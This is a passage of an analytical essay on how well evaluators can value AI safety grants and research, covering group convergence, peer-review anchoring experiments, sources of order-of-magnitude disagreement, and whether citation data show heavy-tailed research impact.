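The published table also has some entries that can't be right. A commenter noticed that one participant's median for the fellowship was 35 but the range was 250 to 320, on a scale where all the grants should sum to about 100. The lower end of the pooled range for the fellowship was −73, although no individual had gone below −2.4.

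Comparing the estimates before and after the discussion is harder still, because the participants reported means the first time and medians the second, which Sempere calls a methodological accident. If the range of 0.1 to 1,000 is a lognormal distribution, its median is 10 and its mean is about 500, so the switch alone would shrink that estimate by a factor of 50. Because medians make the most extreme answers less extreme, the group might have looked closer together even if nobody had changed their mind.

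The new format probably helped too. Some participants found it easier and less painful to divide 100 units than to compare pairs. But anyone who believes one grant is worth 10,000 times another has to give the less valuable one a hundredth of a unit or less, and few people are likely to bother with such fractions. A fixed total also hides any disagreement about how much good the nine grants did in total. One participant, who had become sceptical of pairwise comparisons, attributed the later convergence to common sense and to people moving points between grants.

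The discussion probably brought the participants closer to agreement, at least about which grants mattered most, but these figures don't show how much closer.

### Learning from each other, or giving way

Sempere suggested that the participants may have converged because they now knew the same facts, or because they gave way to social pressure and groupthink. He added that deferring to whoever knows most about each grant could improve the estimates, if the group correctly identifies that person.

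Facts could have changed some of these estimates. Sevilla had noticed that the Wilson Center no longer seemed to be running its seminars and took this as a sign that they hadn't been a great success, though he allowed that they might have influenced somebody important. A participant who knew what the attendees went on to do could quickly have corrected him.

Sempere's briefing also influenced everyone from the start, because it contained some of his own opinions about the grants. Some participants complained and said they had relied on the linked sources, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere wasn't very worried, and compared the briefing to a base rate, which forecasters may reasonably anchor on if it is accurate. A commenter replied that the comparison was no comfort, since Sempere obviously thought his own opinions were accurate. The commenter seems right, because if the opinions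 were wrong, they would have pushed all six people in the same direction, and their agreement would hide the error. If Sempere repeated the exercise, he would limit the briefing to facts and keep any opinions in a separate document, for participants to open after making their own judgements.

On balance, he considered the convergence weak evidence of accuracy. He cited Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates can't go on disagreeing. The theorem is a reason to be suspicious of lasting disagreement, but it doesn't imply that people who agree have reasoned well. Experiments on grant review show that reviewers can converge without learning anything.

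Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two such experiments inside real funding competitions at a US medical school. One competition offered small prizes for ideas about using computation in medicine, and the other offered five awards of up to $50,000 for microbiome research. In total, 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals. After entering their scores, most of them saw a range, such as "2–5", that the researchers had made up and presented as other reviewers' scores. They could then revise their own. Evaluators saw no written criticism and didn't know who the other reviewers were, so they weren't responding to new arguments or trying to please a colleague.

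Many evaluators still moved their scores towards the invented ones. On scales that ran up to 8 or 9, evaluators who saw lower scores than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, compared with people who saw a range that included their own score. A small control group saw only its own scores again, and nobody in it changed anything. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes the result as nearly universal convergence. All but two of the changes did go towards the invented scores, but many evaluators made no change. In the first competition, 47% revised their rating, according to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*.

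The evaluators had a decent reason to reconsider, because they believed that several experts had scored the proposal differently. But those scores contained no information about the proposal, so the agreement they produced was no sign of accuracy. An hour's conversation among friends can presumably produce more of this kind of agreement than anonymous scores can.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* takes its title from the difference between the two effects. The results support, though not conclusively, one commenter's worry after the first experiment that shared criticism would outweigh shared praise. The full comparison is uneven because evaluators who had given a very high score could only see lower ones, and those who had given a very low score could only see higher ones. When Lane and colleagues looked only at evaluators who had given middling scores, the gap shrank. These evaluators lowered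 their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, or by 0.66 and 0.50 after adjusting for the exact starting score.

The evaluators' explanations are consistent with this. In the second competition, those who had seen lower scores tended to go back to the proposal and find more faults. One evaluator lowered a score from 5 to 3 after seeing a range of 1–3, and explained that the applicants hadn't dealt with a confounding factor. That problem was presumably just as visible the first time. Evaluators who had seen similar or higher scores were more likely to write that they stood by their judgement.

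To estimate the effect of sharing real scores, Lane and colleagues selected 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to match the other reviewers' actual scores. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.18 to 1.92 in the first competition and from 1.14 to 0.95 in the second. These changes are modest, but they would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other. Nobody followed the projects to see whether the new winners were better.

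Sempere's participants had a fixed 100 units to give out, so they couldn't become harsher on every grant in the same way. They could still have moved units from grants with obvious weaknesses to grants that nobody had criticised.

Unlike invented scores, a face-to-face discussion lets people exchange facts and arguments, so a study of review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a closer comparison. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents the results. Four panels of experienced reviewers discussed and scored the same grant applications. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Before the discussions, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels, but −0.05 between panels.

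Each panel had reached a fairly firm view of the applications, but the panels' views were unrelated. If the discussions had mostly brought out facts about the applications, the panels should have moved in roughly the same direction. Each may have turned up different facts, but a funder who saw only one panel would have mistaken its consensus for knowledge. One likely reason for the agreement within panels is that a few people speak first. According to *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019), members of NIH panels anchor their scores to those that the assigned reviewers, usually three, have already announced.

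The results of a 2012 Finnish experiment were slightly more favorable to discussion. Boudreau describes how Fogelholm and colleagues divided 30 reviewers into two matched panels that assessed the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the panels agreed somewhat better than chance, but no better than they would have without it. Their consensus scores differed by two or more points on a six-point scale for 26% of the proposals, compared with 14% when the researchers averaged the scores that two reviewers in each panel had given beforehand. The consensus scores were also lower on average, which again suggests that discussion draws attention to faults.

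Sempere's six participants valued finished grants, while the NIH reviewers scored biomedical proposals on a short scale. The results of a four-year-old grant are partly on record, so Sempere's participants had more facts to share and may have learned more from their discussion. But Sempere had only one group, and the NIH panels would have looked just as successful if the researchers had run only one.

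Sempere suggested having a separate group, or a separate person with good judgement, value the same grants independently. By his time estimates, a second group of five or six people would need 10 to 30 hours in total, which is very little work to check how $4.1 million was spent.

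## Why do the estimates differ by factors of ten or more?

Evaluators can reach very different estimates because they multiply several uncertain numbers, answer different questions, hold different views of how AI will go, use numbers differently, or answer erratically. These causes call for different remedies. For example, clearer definitions would help when evaluators are answering different questions, but not when they disagree about how AI will go.

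### Small disagreements multiply

An evaluator could value a safety paper by multiplying five numbers: the chance that its method works, the number of developers who adopt it, the harm each of them avoids, how much sooner the method arrives because of the paper, and the seriousness of the problem. Suppose that evaluators' estimates of each number are lognormally distributed, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. A typical pair would then differ by a factor of three on any one number, which is a fairly ordinary disagreement.

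If the five disagreements are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the product is

√(5 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.1 orders of magnitude.

The middle 90% of evaluators then span about 3.7 orders of magnitude, so the highest of them values the paper nearly 5,000 times as much as the lowest. A typical pair of evaluators differs by a factor of 12, even though no one holds an unusual opinion on any question.

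The five numbers also probably aren't independent, since someone who likes a line of research will tend to be optimistic about all of them. If each evaluator were equally optimistic or pessimistic about all five, a typical pair of evaluators would differ by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

The reviews of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith are a real example. He estimated the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 by splitting the claim into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. He published twelve reviewers' responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) and later added those of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. On three of the premises, Carlsmith's probabilities were 65%, 40% and 95%, and the superforecasters' were 25%, 5% and 40%, which differ by factors of between two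 and eight.

The size of the disagreement with Carlsmith depends on how the superforecasters' answers are combined. Carlsmith's overall probability was 5% and theirs was 1%, a fivefold difference. But *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that multiplying their median for each premise gives about 0.2%, which is 25 times lower than Carlsmith's figure. The two totals may differ because some forecasters did not assume the earlier premises when judging the later ones, or because they avoided extreme probabilities.

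### Reworking an estimate for the governance grant

Sempere tried this kind of multiplication on GovAI, the Oxford group that received the governance grant in his second experiment. He valued all of the group's work, not only the grant. In his scenario, DeepMind builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, in Britain before 2030, and GovAI's influence makes a good outcome more likely. He gave each step a single number and then a 90% range.

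| Step | Single number | 90% range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% |
| It happens in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| DeepMind builds it, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome by | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Product, in basis points of existential risk | 16.2 | | about 5 |

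Sempere reported 8.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) from the single numbers, but multiplying them gives 16.2. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50% chance of a good outcome, which the rise from 50% to 55% already accounts for.

Sempere reported 52 basis points when he used ranges, but a few lines later he used 72. If the ranges are lognormal distributions cut off at 100%, as in his code, their product averages about 5.2 basis points, so the 52 looks like a misplaced decimal point. He said that a change of about one order of magnitude shouldn't surprise anyone. He believed that switching to ranges had raised the estimate about sixfold, but with his inputs the switch lowered it to about a third of its previous value.

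His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds after the corrections, if one accepts the inputs. He used Zhang's estimate that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by one basis point. At that price, a reduction of 5 basis points is worth at least $500 million, more than 1,000 times the Oxford grant.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The 90% range of the product runs from about 0.06 to 21 basis points, or 2.6 orders of magnitude, which reflects only one person's uncertainty. More than half of the variance on the logarithmic scale comes from the last step, GovAI's effect on the outcome. Sempere chose 5 points mostly because Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. A commenter disagreed with Sempere about both the numbers and which ones to multiply.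 The commenter thought the result too optimistic and objected that the model left out what GovAI itself probably saw as its main contribution, building the field of AI governance.

### Different questions in the same words

In the first experiment, Sevilla sometimes judged a document by its readership and sometimes by how hard it would be to replace. More careful instructions can reduce this inconsistency, but a survey by the blogger Scott Alexander shows that they have to cover a lot.

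Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value a list of goods. He received 61 responses and kept 50. Most of those he dropped had failed a comprehension check. The unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, readers asked what this meant. "Creating" a researcher could mean recruiting and retraining somebody, or everything that had made that person a good candidate. It was also unclear whether a "technical AI academic" had to be a professor or could be a doctoral student, and whether some items stood for a year of work or a whole career, which differ by a factor of 20 if a career lasts 20 years.

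Another commenter had trouble with the survey's description of an "exceptional" technical researcher, because he guessed that people who fit it might differ in impact by four orders of magnitude or more. Two respondents who pictured different people could therefore disagree by a factor of 10,000 even if they agreed about the value of every actual researcher.

In a comment on Sempere's first experiment, David Reinstein described a further difficulty with valuing research papers. He was looking for ways to rate papers for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, and thought it inadequate to multiply a finding's chance of being true by its value if true. A study that only narrows the uncertainty can still be valuable because it improves a funder's or government's decisions. But an evaluator who counts only those decisions will miss the paper's influence on other researchers.

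A simple experiment could measure how much of the spread comes from wording. Half of a group would answer a one-line question, and the other half would answer the same question with the baseline, the time period and the kinds of benefit spelled out. If the second half's answers were no closer together than the first half's, the disagreement would have to come from something other than wording.

### Different views of how AI will go

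Some disagreements remain even when the terms are clearly defined. Alexander's median respondents valued a five-point improvement in US AI policy at about the same as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 32.5 makers of explanatory videos. One commenter found this absurdly low for a government that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another, who had read the survey's definition of the five points but hadn't thought about the choice much, would probably still have taken the video makers. The two seem to have understood the question the same way but disagreed about how much governments matter.

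Alexander also asked what $1 million would be worth in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer was equivalent to eight researchers, or $125,000 each. He warned that the estimates varied widely, and rounded the figure to $100,000. According to one commenter, that is still four to five times the cost of adding a person to a MATS cohort.

Separating the respondents by policy or technical experience didn't change the results enough to interest Alexander, and neither did giving more weight to the people he trusted most. So professional background doesn't seem to explain much of the spread. But a commenter who analysed the raw answers, leaving out two questions that Alexander had added partway through, found three fairly clear clusters. People who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and the same was true of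 outreach and of technical research. Random errors wouldn't produce this pattern. A habit of writing large numbers wouldn't either, because it would raise a person's answers in all three areas. The most likely explanation is that respondents had consistent opinions about which kinds of work matter, although those opinions could be wrong.

Estimates of the danger itself differ more. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, agreed to publish their answers to a survey. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. The highest was 19 times the lowest, a gap of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The median was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

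Wording probably explains part of this range as well. One respondent wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

The range of estimates would probably have been wider if the organisers had invited different people. One critic complained that they had invited people who largely shared one set of views, which he thought covered perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and had circulated memos arguing for one of the priorities that ranked highest. An organiser agreed that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature and that many had probably answered before reading them.

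Another commenter's comparison supports the critic's first point. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included subject experts and superforecasters, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. That is a gap of 5.6 orders of magnitude, even without the seven people who answered zero. The summit's estimates also include permanent disempowerment, so the two sets aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that the 59 attendees came from a narrow part of the range.

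### What cancels in a ratio

These disagreements matter less when evaluators compare two safety projects. Suppose that S is the value of the future, R is the chance of a catastrophe from AI, and papers A and B remove fractions *a* and *b* of that risk. Then

value of A / value of B = (S × R × a) / (S × R × b) = a / b.

An evaluator who puts R at 95% values each paper 19 times as highly as one who puts it at 5%. But if they agree about *a* and *b*, they assign the same ratios between papers' values. Those ratios differ only when the evaluators disagree about a paper's own path to impact.

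*Relative value functions* illustrates the same principle with money. Someone very unsure how money converts into health might value $1 at anywhere from 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and $5 at 0.005 to 500. If the two estimates were unrelated, $5 could be worth anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000 times as much as $1. But both depend on the same uncertain conversion, which cancels when they are compared, so the ratio is close to 5.

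Ratios can also add disagreement, because they introduce uncertainty about the second item. In the five-number example, suppose papers A and B share two of the numbers and each has three of its own. The ratio then has six sources of disagreement, and its standard deviation is 1.2 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the 1.1 for one paper alone. If the papers share four numbers and differ in one, the standard deviation falls to 0.7. Ratios therefore reduce disagreement when the items are similar, such as two papers about detecting deception in language models, but not necessarily when they are as different as a seminar series and a theorem.

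Opinions about AI often don't cancel out when comparing projects, because they affect the value of some projects more than others. A scholarship that produces its first useful researcher in six years is worth little to someone who expects AGI in three, while a tool that developers can use next month keeps its value. At the 2026 summit, respondents who put a 50% chance of AGI at 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and those with later dates leaned towards spending less.

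The participants in the 2022 experiments gave ratios, so the general level of risk can't explain all of their disagreements. For example, Leech and Sevilla disagreed about whether the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda was worth more than *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Both works are about humanity's long-term future, so valuing that future more or less wouldn't bring their answers much closer. It could help explain their 2,000-fold gap over the agenda's value relative to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, because a bestseller about psychology does much of its good in other ways.

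### Disagreement about the sign

Safety work can also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy invited grant proposals for tests of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. Better tests would show governments and companies what the systems can do, but they would also give developers a target to optimise for. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, the pseudonymous defun (2024) objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were also developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark.

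The programme officer behind the call expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI, but thought the benefits outweighed this harm. Before launching the call, the officer surveyed 47 senior people in the field. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven said they had felt torn at first. A critic pointed out that the survey wasn't anonymous and that its sender had a lot of influence over funding, so the replies may understate the opposition.

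When a project has both benefits and harms, moderate disagreement about either can greatly change the net value. Suppose three evaluators agree that a benchmark does 10 units of good, but they put the harm at 1, 9 and 11 units. Their net values are 9, 1 and −1. The first two differ by a factor of nine. The second and third have opposite signs, so a factor can't describe the gap between them, although those evaluators disagree by only two units of harm. Asking evaluators to estimate the good and the harm separately would be more informative for work like this.

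### Long scales, short scales and erratic answers

Leech's values for the fifteen documents spanned more than twice as many orders of magnitude as Moorhouse's, so "100 times as valuable" may have been a stronger statement from Moorhouse than from Leech. One commenter on the first experiment suggested converting the values to z-scores, which have the same average and spread for each person. Sempere replied that he had started expressing each value as a share of the rater's total instead.

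Compressing Leech's scale to the length of Moorhouse's would turn a factor of 10,000 into about 40. This corrects his estimates if he just tends to write large numbers, but it discards his opinion if he believes that research varies so much. He defended a gap of eleven orders of magnitude between two of the documents with an explicit calculation, which suggests that he believed it. Rescaling also can't change the order of two items, so it can't reconcile Leech and Sevilla on the five shared questions where they disagreed about which document was better.

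Evaluators could test whether they tend to understate or overstate ratios by estimating some with known answers, such as the ratio between the populations of two cities or the sales of two books. Someone who consistently understates these ratios probably also understates how much pieces of research differ in value.

Inconsistent answers account for some of the remaining disagreement. For Leech and Sevilla, the inconsistency that Moss measured would typically produce a gap of a factor of two to five, while the actual gap was a factor of ten. Comparing the squares of these gaps on a logarithmic scale suggests that inconsistency produced between an eighth and a half of the variance in their disagreement, though this is a rough figure for one pair of people.

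Asking the same people the same questions again would better show how much one person's answers vary. Hauke Hillebrandt suggested this in the comments on the first experiment, and Sempere's planned improvements included repeating the questions on another day. Moss saw no objection to repeating questions as long as some time passed in between. If Leech's answers changed as much from one month to the next as they differ from Sevilla's, there would be little disagreement left to explain. Participants in the second experiment valued the same grants twice, but by two different methods, so a mismatch could come from the method as well as from the person.

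### Can anyone judge impact without studying it?

Zhang complained that he had little intuition for the impact of research he hadn't studied because, he argued, most of that impact depends on whether a few very specific things happen. For example, a particular funder might make a better or worse decision because of a report, or particular people might join the field because of a blog post. The effect of Shannon's paper might depend on whether having his version of information theory earlier encouraged more dangerous approaches to AI. Zhang added, half joking, that his objection might just be an excuse for his own poor rankings.

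Suppose a report does one unit of good for its ordinary readers and has a one-in-ten chance of persuading a funder to move money in a way that does 1,000 units of good. An evaluator who knows about the funder values the report at about 101 units, and one who doesn't values it at 1. Both may be consistent. This is a more serious problem than noise, because asking the second evaluator ten more times, or asking ten other people who hadn't heard of the funder, wouldn't correct the error.

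Sempere's estimate for GovAI fits this description because it depends heavily on one person's job at DeepMind. He came to prefer explicit models like that one for important decisions, since other people can inspect and challenge each step, and he kept quick comparisons for less important ones. But the path a model describes may not be the main one, as the commenter's objection about field-building shows.

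If Zhang is right, evaluators who investigate should change their estimates a lot and end up closer together. A funder could test this by having two groups value the same ten grants. One group would work from short descriptions. The other would spend a day on each grant, asking the recipients what they had produced, other funders whether the work had affected their decisions, and newcomers to the field what had brought them in. The investigators would have to work separately, because people who talk may converge without learning anything. If they still differed by a factor of 100 after finding the same facts, missing information couldn't be the main cause, and the funder could then compare their assumptions about what would have happened without each grant.

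## Is the impact of research heavy-tailed, or do noisy estimates make it look so?

An evaluator's errors widen the spread of her estimates, so she may rate a few papers far above the rest even if all of them are equally valuable. Citations are a useful check because they are counted rather than estimated. They measure attention from other researchers, which is only part of what a funder cares about, but they are available for millions of papers.

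### How unequal are citations?

Redner's *How Popular is Your Paper?* (1998) counted the citations that 783,339 scientific papers from 1981 had received by June 1997. The average was 8.6, but 47% of the papers had none and 81% had ten or fewer. Only 64 papers had more than 1,000, and the most cited had 8,907. For the 12,000 most cited papers, a plot of citations against rank is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. That line implies that the top 1% of papers received roughly 23% of all citations.

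The lognormal distribution has a simple rule for such shares. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

share of the top 1% = Φ(σ − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The top 1% of papers start 2.33 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. Counting citations instead of papers gives the highly cited ones more weight, which moves the curve up by σ standard deviations, so the same cut-off is now only 2.33 − σ above the middle. The top 1% hold about 9% of the total when σ is 1, 37% when it is 2 and 75% when it is 3. An order of magnitude is 2.3 natural-log units. Redner's 23% corresponds to a σ of about 1.6, or 0.7 of an order.

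Citations are less unequal within a single field. *Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) summarises earlier studies in which the top 2% of a field's articles held about 13.5% of its citations on average. That corresponds to a σ just under 1. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (Rodríguez Navarro and Brito, 2018) uses a σ of 1 to simulate a field of 150,000 papers. Its simulated papers average nine citations, the most common number is two, and a paper needs 56 to reach the top 1%. Redner's figure is higher partly because he pooled fields with different citation habits, and partly because his papers had 16 years to collect citations, compared with five in the later studies.

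Citations are spread unequally across each researcher's own papers, as well as between researchers. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026) analyzed 25 selected scientists and found that, on average, the top 1% of a scientist's articles held 30% of that scientist's citations, and the bottom half held less than 4%. The top 1% may be only two or three papers, so the figure varies a lot between scientists. Still, even a funder who could identify the best researchers would face large differences between the papers they go on to write.

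### A power law, a lognormal or neither?

The share of the top 1% is a poor guide to the very largest successes, which depend on how the tail continues. Redner inferred a power law with an exponent of about 3, under which the number of papers above a citation threshold falls roughly 100-fold each time the threshold rises tenfold. But he also found that no single curve fitted the whole range of citation counts.

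Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, fitted curves to the citation counts of 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. A lognormal fitted the 99.7% of papers with fewer than 400 citations, and a power law fitted well up to about 1,000. The 190 papers beyond that point had more citations than either curve predicted. Golosovsky and Solomon call them runaways because they keep gaining citations after 15 to 20 years, when most papers have stopped.

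Physics may be unusual, though. Brzezinski tested 2.2 million articles in 27 fields and rejected the power law in 13, including computer science, mathematics and engineering. In most of those 13, the tail falls off faster than a power law. In the other 14, he usually couldn't tell a power law from other models, and it seemed to be the best model only in physics and astronomy. Even where a power law fits, it usually describes less than 1% of the papers.

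Computer science is the closest of these fields to technical alignment research, so the better guess is that alignment research also has a tail thinner than a power law. This would be hard to check on alignment papers alone. According to Golosovsky and Solomon, a lognormal and a power law fit a set of about 1,000 papers equally well, and runaways become visible only in sets of more than 10,000. A simulation by Rodríguez Navarro and Brito shows why the two distributions are hard to tell apart in small sets. Its top 1,500 papers come from a lognormal, but on logarithmic scales they lie close to a power law's straight line until about the last 20.

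### Citations within AI safety

Nobody seems to have published the share of citations that goes to the top 1% of AI safety papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, using a very broad definition. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, they averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. An average can't show how unevenly citations are spread, since 100 papers with 28 citations each have the same average as one paper with 2,800 and 99 with none.

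*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. This shows that citations are concentrated in a few institutions, but not whether they are concentrated in a few papers, because a company's total could come from one famous paper or fifty moderately successful ones.

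Neighbouring fields give a rough idea of what to expect:

- At a Brazilian AI conference, the top 1% of 1,046 papers had 27% of the citations, according to *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026). The median paper had two citations and the average was 6.5.
- Among papers that apply AI in the sciences, the top 20% receive about 80% of the citations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). If the distribution is lognormal, that gives the top 1% about 26%.
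- In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found a median of 9 citations and an average of 93.5 across 692 papers. In a lognormal distribution, the average divided by the median is e^(σ²/2), so σ would be about 2.2 and the top 1% would hold about 43%.

The third calculation is crude. Applied to the Brazilian conference, it gives 21% instead of the actual 27%. It also mixes old papers with new ones that have had little time to collect citations, which adds to the inequality. For AI safety, a share between a quarter and a half would be a reasonable guess, though it would leave out forum posts, where a good deal of alignment research appears.

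### How much of the inequality is real value?

Multiplying factors together can produce a real heavy tail in the value of papers. If a paper's value is the product of five independent factors, each of which varies between papers by half an order of magnitude, the top 1% of papers hold about 60% of the value. But the tail is heavy only if the factors vary a lot. When a commenter on the review by Daniel and Todd multiplied two quantities that each vary as IQ scores do, the top 1% held only 1.6% of the total. The number of people who use a method can easily differ a thousandfold between papers, which is much more than the hours that researchers put in can differ.

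Researchers tend to cite what others have already cited, so a paper's early lead grows through cumulative advantage. Golosovsky and Solomon estimated that a paper with ten times as many citations as another of the same age gains new ones 16 to 19 times as fast. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) attributes the long tails in AI partly to this process. Researchers who need a reference for a familiar claim often copy the usual one, which increases that paper's credit but not its value.

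Some of the advantage is real, however. A benchmark becomes more useful as more groups use it, because their results become comparable. Golosovsky and Solomon followed 89 physics papers from 1984 that all had 30 or 31 citations after three years. By 2008, the least cited had 40 and the most cited had 2,254. The most cited paper introduced a method for calculating the properties of metals that other researchers could apply to their own problems. We can't tell from citation counts whether it pulled ahead because it was more useful, because it was already famous, or both.

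The objection most relevant to funding is that citations can overstate a paper's value when a similar paper could have replaced it. In an invented example, two teams publish methods for detecting lies by language models. One method catches 90% of lies and the other 87%. Nearly everybody adopts the first method, and its paper gets 1,000 citations while the other gets ten. Without the first paper, developers would have used the second method and missed three more lies in every hundred. The first paper's counterfactual value is therefore small, even though it has 100 times as many citations.

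Several commenters on Daniel and Todd argued along these lines. One said that people all cite the same paper even if it isn't much better than the next best. Another doubted that a researcher who gets 1,000 more citations is worth proportionally more to fund, since a slightly weaker researcher's work might be nearly as good and the best researcher would build on it anyway. Daniel replied that an altruistic funder should care about outcomes, whether they come from talent or luck. That's true, but it doesn't answer the objection that citations can overstate differences in outcomes.

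How much the objection matters depends on how long a substitute would have taken to appear. That may be a few weeks in a crowded area, or years if only one group is studying the problem. This delay is one more factor in the product, and it varies widely, so counterfactual value could be even more unequal than total value. But the papers with the most counterfactual value wouldn't necessarily be the most cited.

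Other evidence suggests that citations are a weak guide to single papers. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito defend citation counts for comparing countries and large institutions, where they track Nobel Prizes, but reject them for judging individual papers or researchers. They note that some discoveries that later won a Nobel Prize attracted little attention for some time. HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, an analysis of 399,881 AI papers, uses citations in the first five years to measure visibility and a separate index to measure whether a paper redirected later research. Citation counts also can't be negative, so a paper that made dangerous AI easier to build could look like a great success.

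### How errors stretch the scale

Unlike citations, which are at least observed events, the values in Sempere's experiments are opinions, and their errors add to the apparent inequality. If the true values and the errors are both lognormal and independent, the top-share rule gives the results below. The last column shows how much of the true value is in the papers that the evaluator puts in her top 1%.

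| Spread of true values (orders of magnitude) | Spread of errors (orders of magnitude) | Real share of the top 1% | Apparent share of the top 1% | Real share of the papers that look best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 24% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12% | 60% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 49% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 49% | 82% | 24% |

If true values vary by half an order of magnitude and errors by a whole one, the top 1% of papers appear to hold 60% of the value, but the 1% that are really the most valuable hold 12%. The top 1% also appear to hold 60% if true values vary by a whole order of magnitude and errors by half of one, so nobody could tell from a single evaluator's list which case is true. The papers in the top 1% of that list hold 3.5% of the real value in the first case and 40% in the second.

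In Sempere's second experiment, one participant gave 71% of the value to one grant and 21% to another. Noise alone can produce estimates like these. If nine grants were equally valuable and an evaluator's errors had a spread of one order of magnitude, her top grant would typically get about 66% of the total and the next about 18%. The participant may still have been right. Purely random errors would have put different grants at the top for different people, whereas all six final ranges for the Oxford grant included about half of the total value. But the participants gave those ranges after discussing the grants, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

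Noise is a less convincing explanation for the fifteen documents in Sempere's first experiment. The six scales spanned 7.6 orders of magnitude on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 orders if the fifteen values came from a bell curve on a log scale. If Moss's agreement figure of 0.70 is roughly the share of that variance that the raters had in common, the shared part still has a standard deviation of about 1.8 orders. In a lognormal distribution with that spread, the top 1% would hold 97% of the value.

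Sempere chose documents that ranged from a forum comment to the founding paper of information theory. Such a selection can show that documents differ enormously in value, but not what share of the total value comes from the top 1%. To estimate that share for alignment research, evaluators would have to value a random sample of it. They would also have to work separately, so that the variation they agree on could serve as an estimate of the real differences. This method would still count any mistakes they share as real differences.

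An evaluator who avoids extreme numbers may compress the scale, so the scale's length is only weak evidence for or against a heavy tail.

The same problem affects estimates for global health programmes, which rest on far more evidence than anybody has about alignment papers. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tests such estimates from the Disease Control Priorities project and finds that a power law fits them well, and a lognormal about as well. The post concedes that errors in the estimates make the tail look fatter than it is.

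### Predicted value is less unequal than outcomes

Funders pay for most research before they know the results, so the inequality that matters to them is the part they can predict. Daniel and Todd built their review around the distinction between actual and predicted performance. Their range of 4% to over 80% for the share of the top 1% describes actual performance. They found much thinner evidence on how unequal people's predicted performance is.

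Daniel and Todd judged predicted performance to be heavy-tailed in only one relevant area, science. Past citations predict future citations and prizes such as the Nobel, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. But they warn that the distribution of predicted performance could be thin-tailed or heavy-tailed with the same correlation.

The top-share rule can be extended to imperfect predictions. Suppose predictions and outcomes are both lognormal, and *r* is the correlation between their logarithms. The 1% of projects with the highest predicted value then hold a share of Φ(*r*σ − 2.33) of the eventual value. If outcomes vary by one order of magnitude, a funder with perfect foresight could find the 1% of projects that hold 49% of the value. With a correlation of 0.5, the funder's top 1% would hold 12%, and with a correlation of 0.3 it would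 hold 5%. How high *r* is for alignment research depends on whether experts can recognise outliers in advance.

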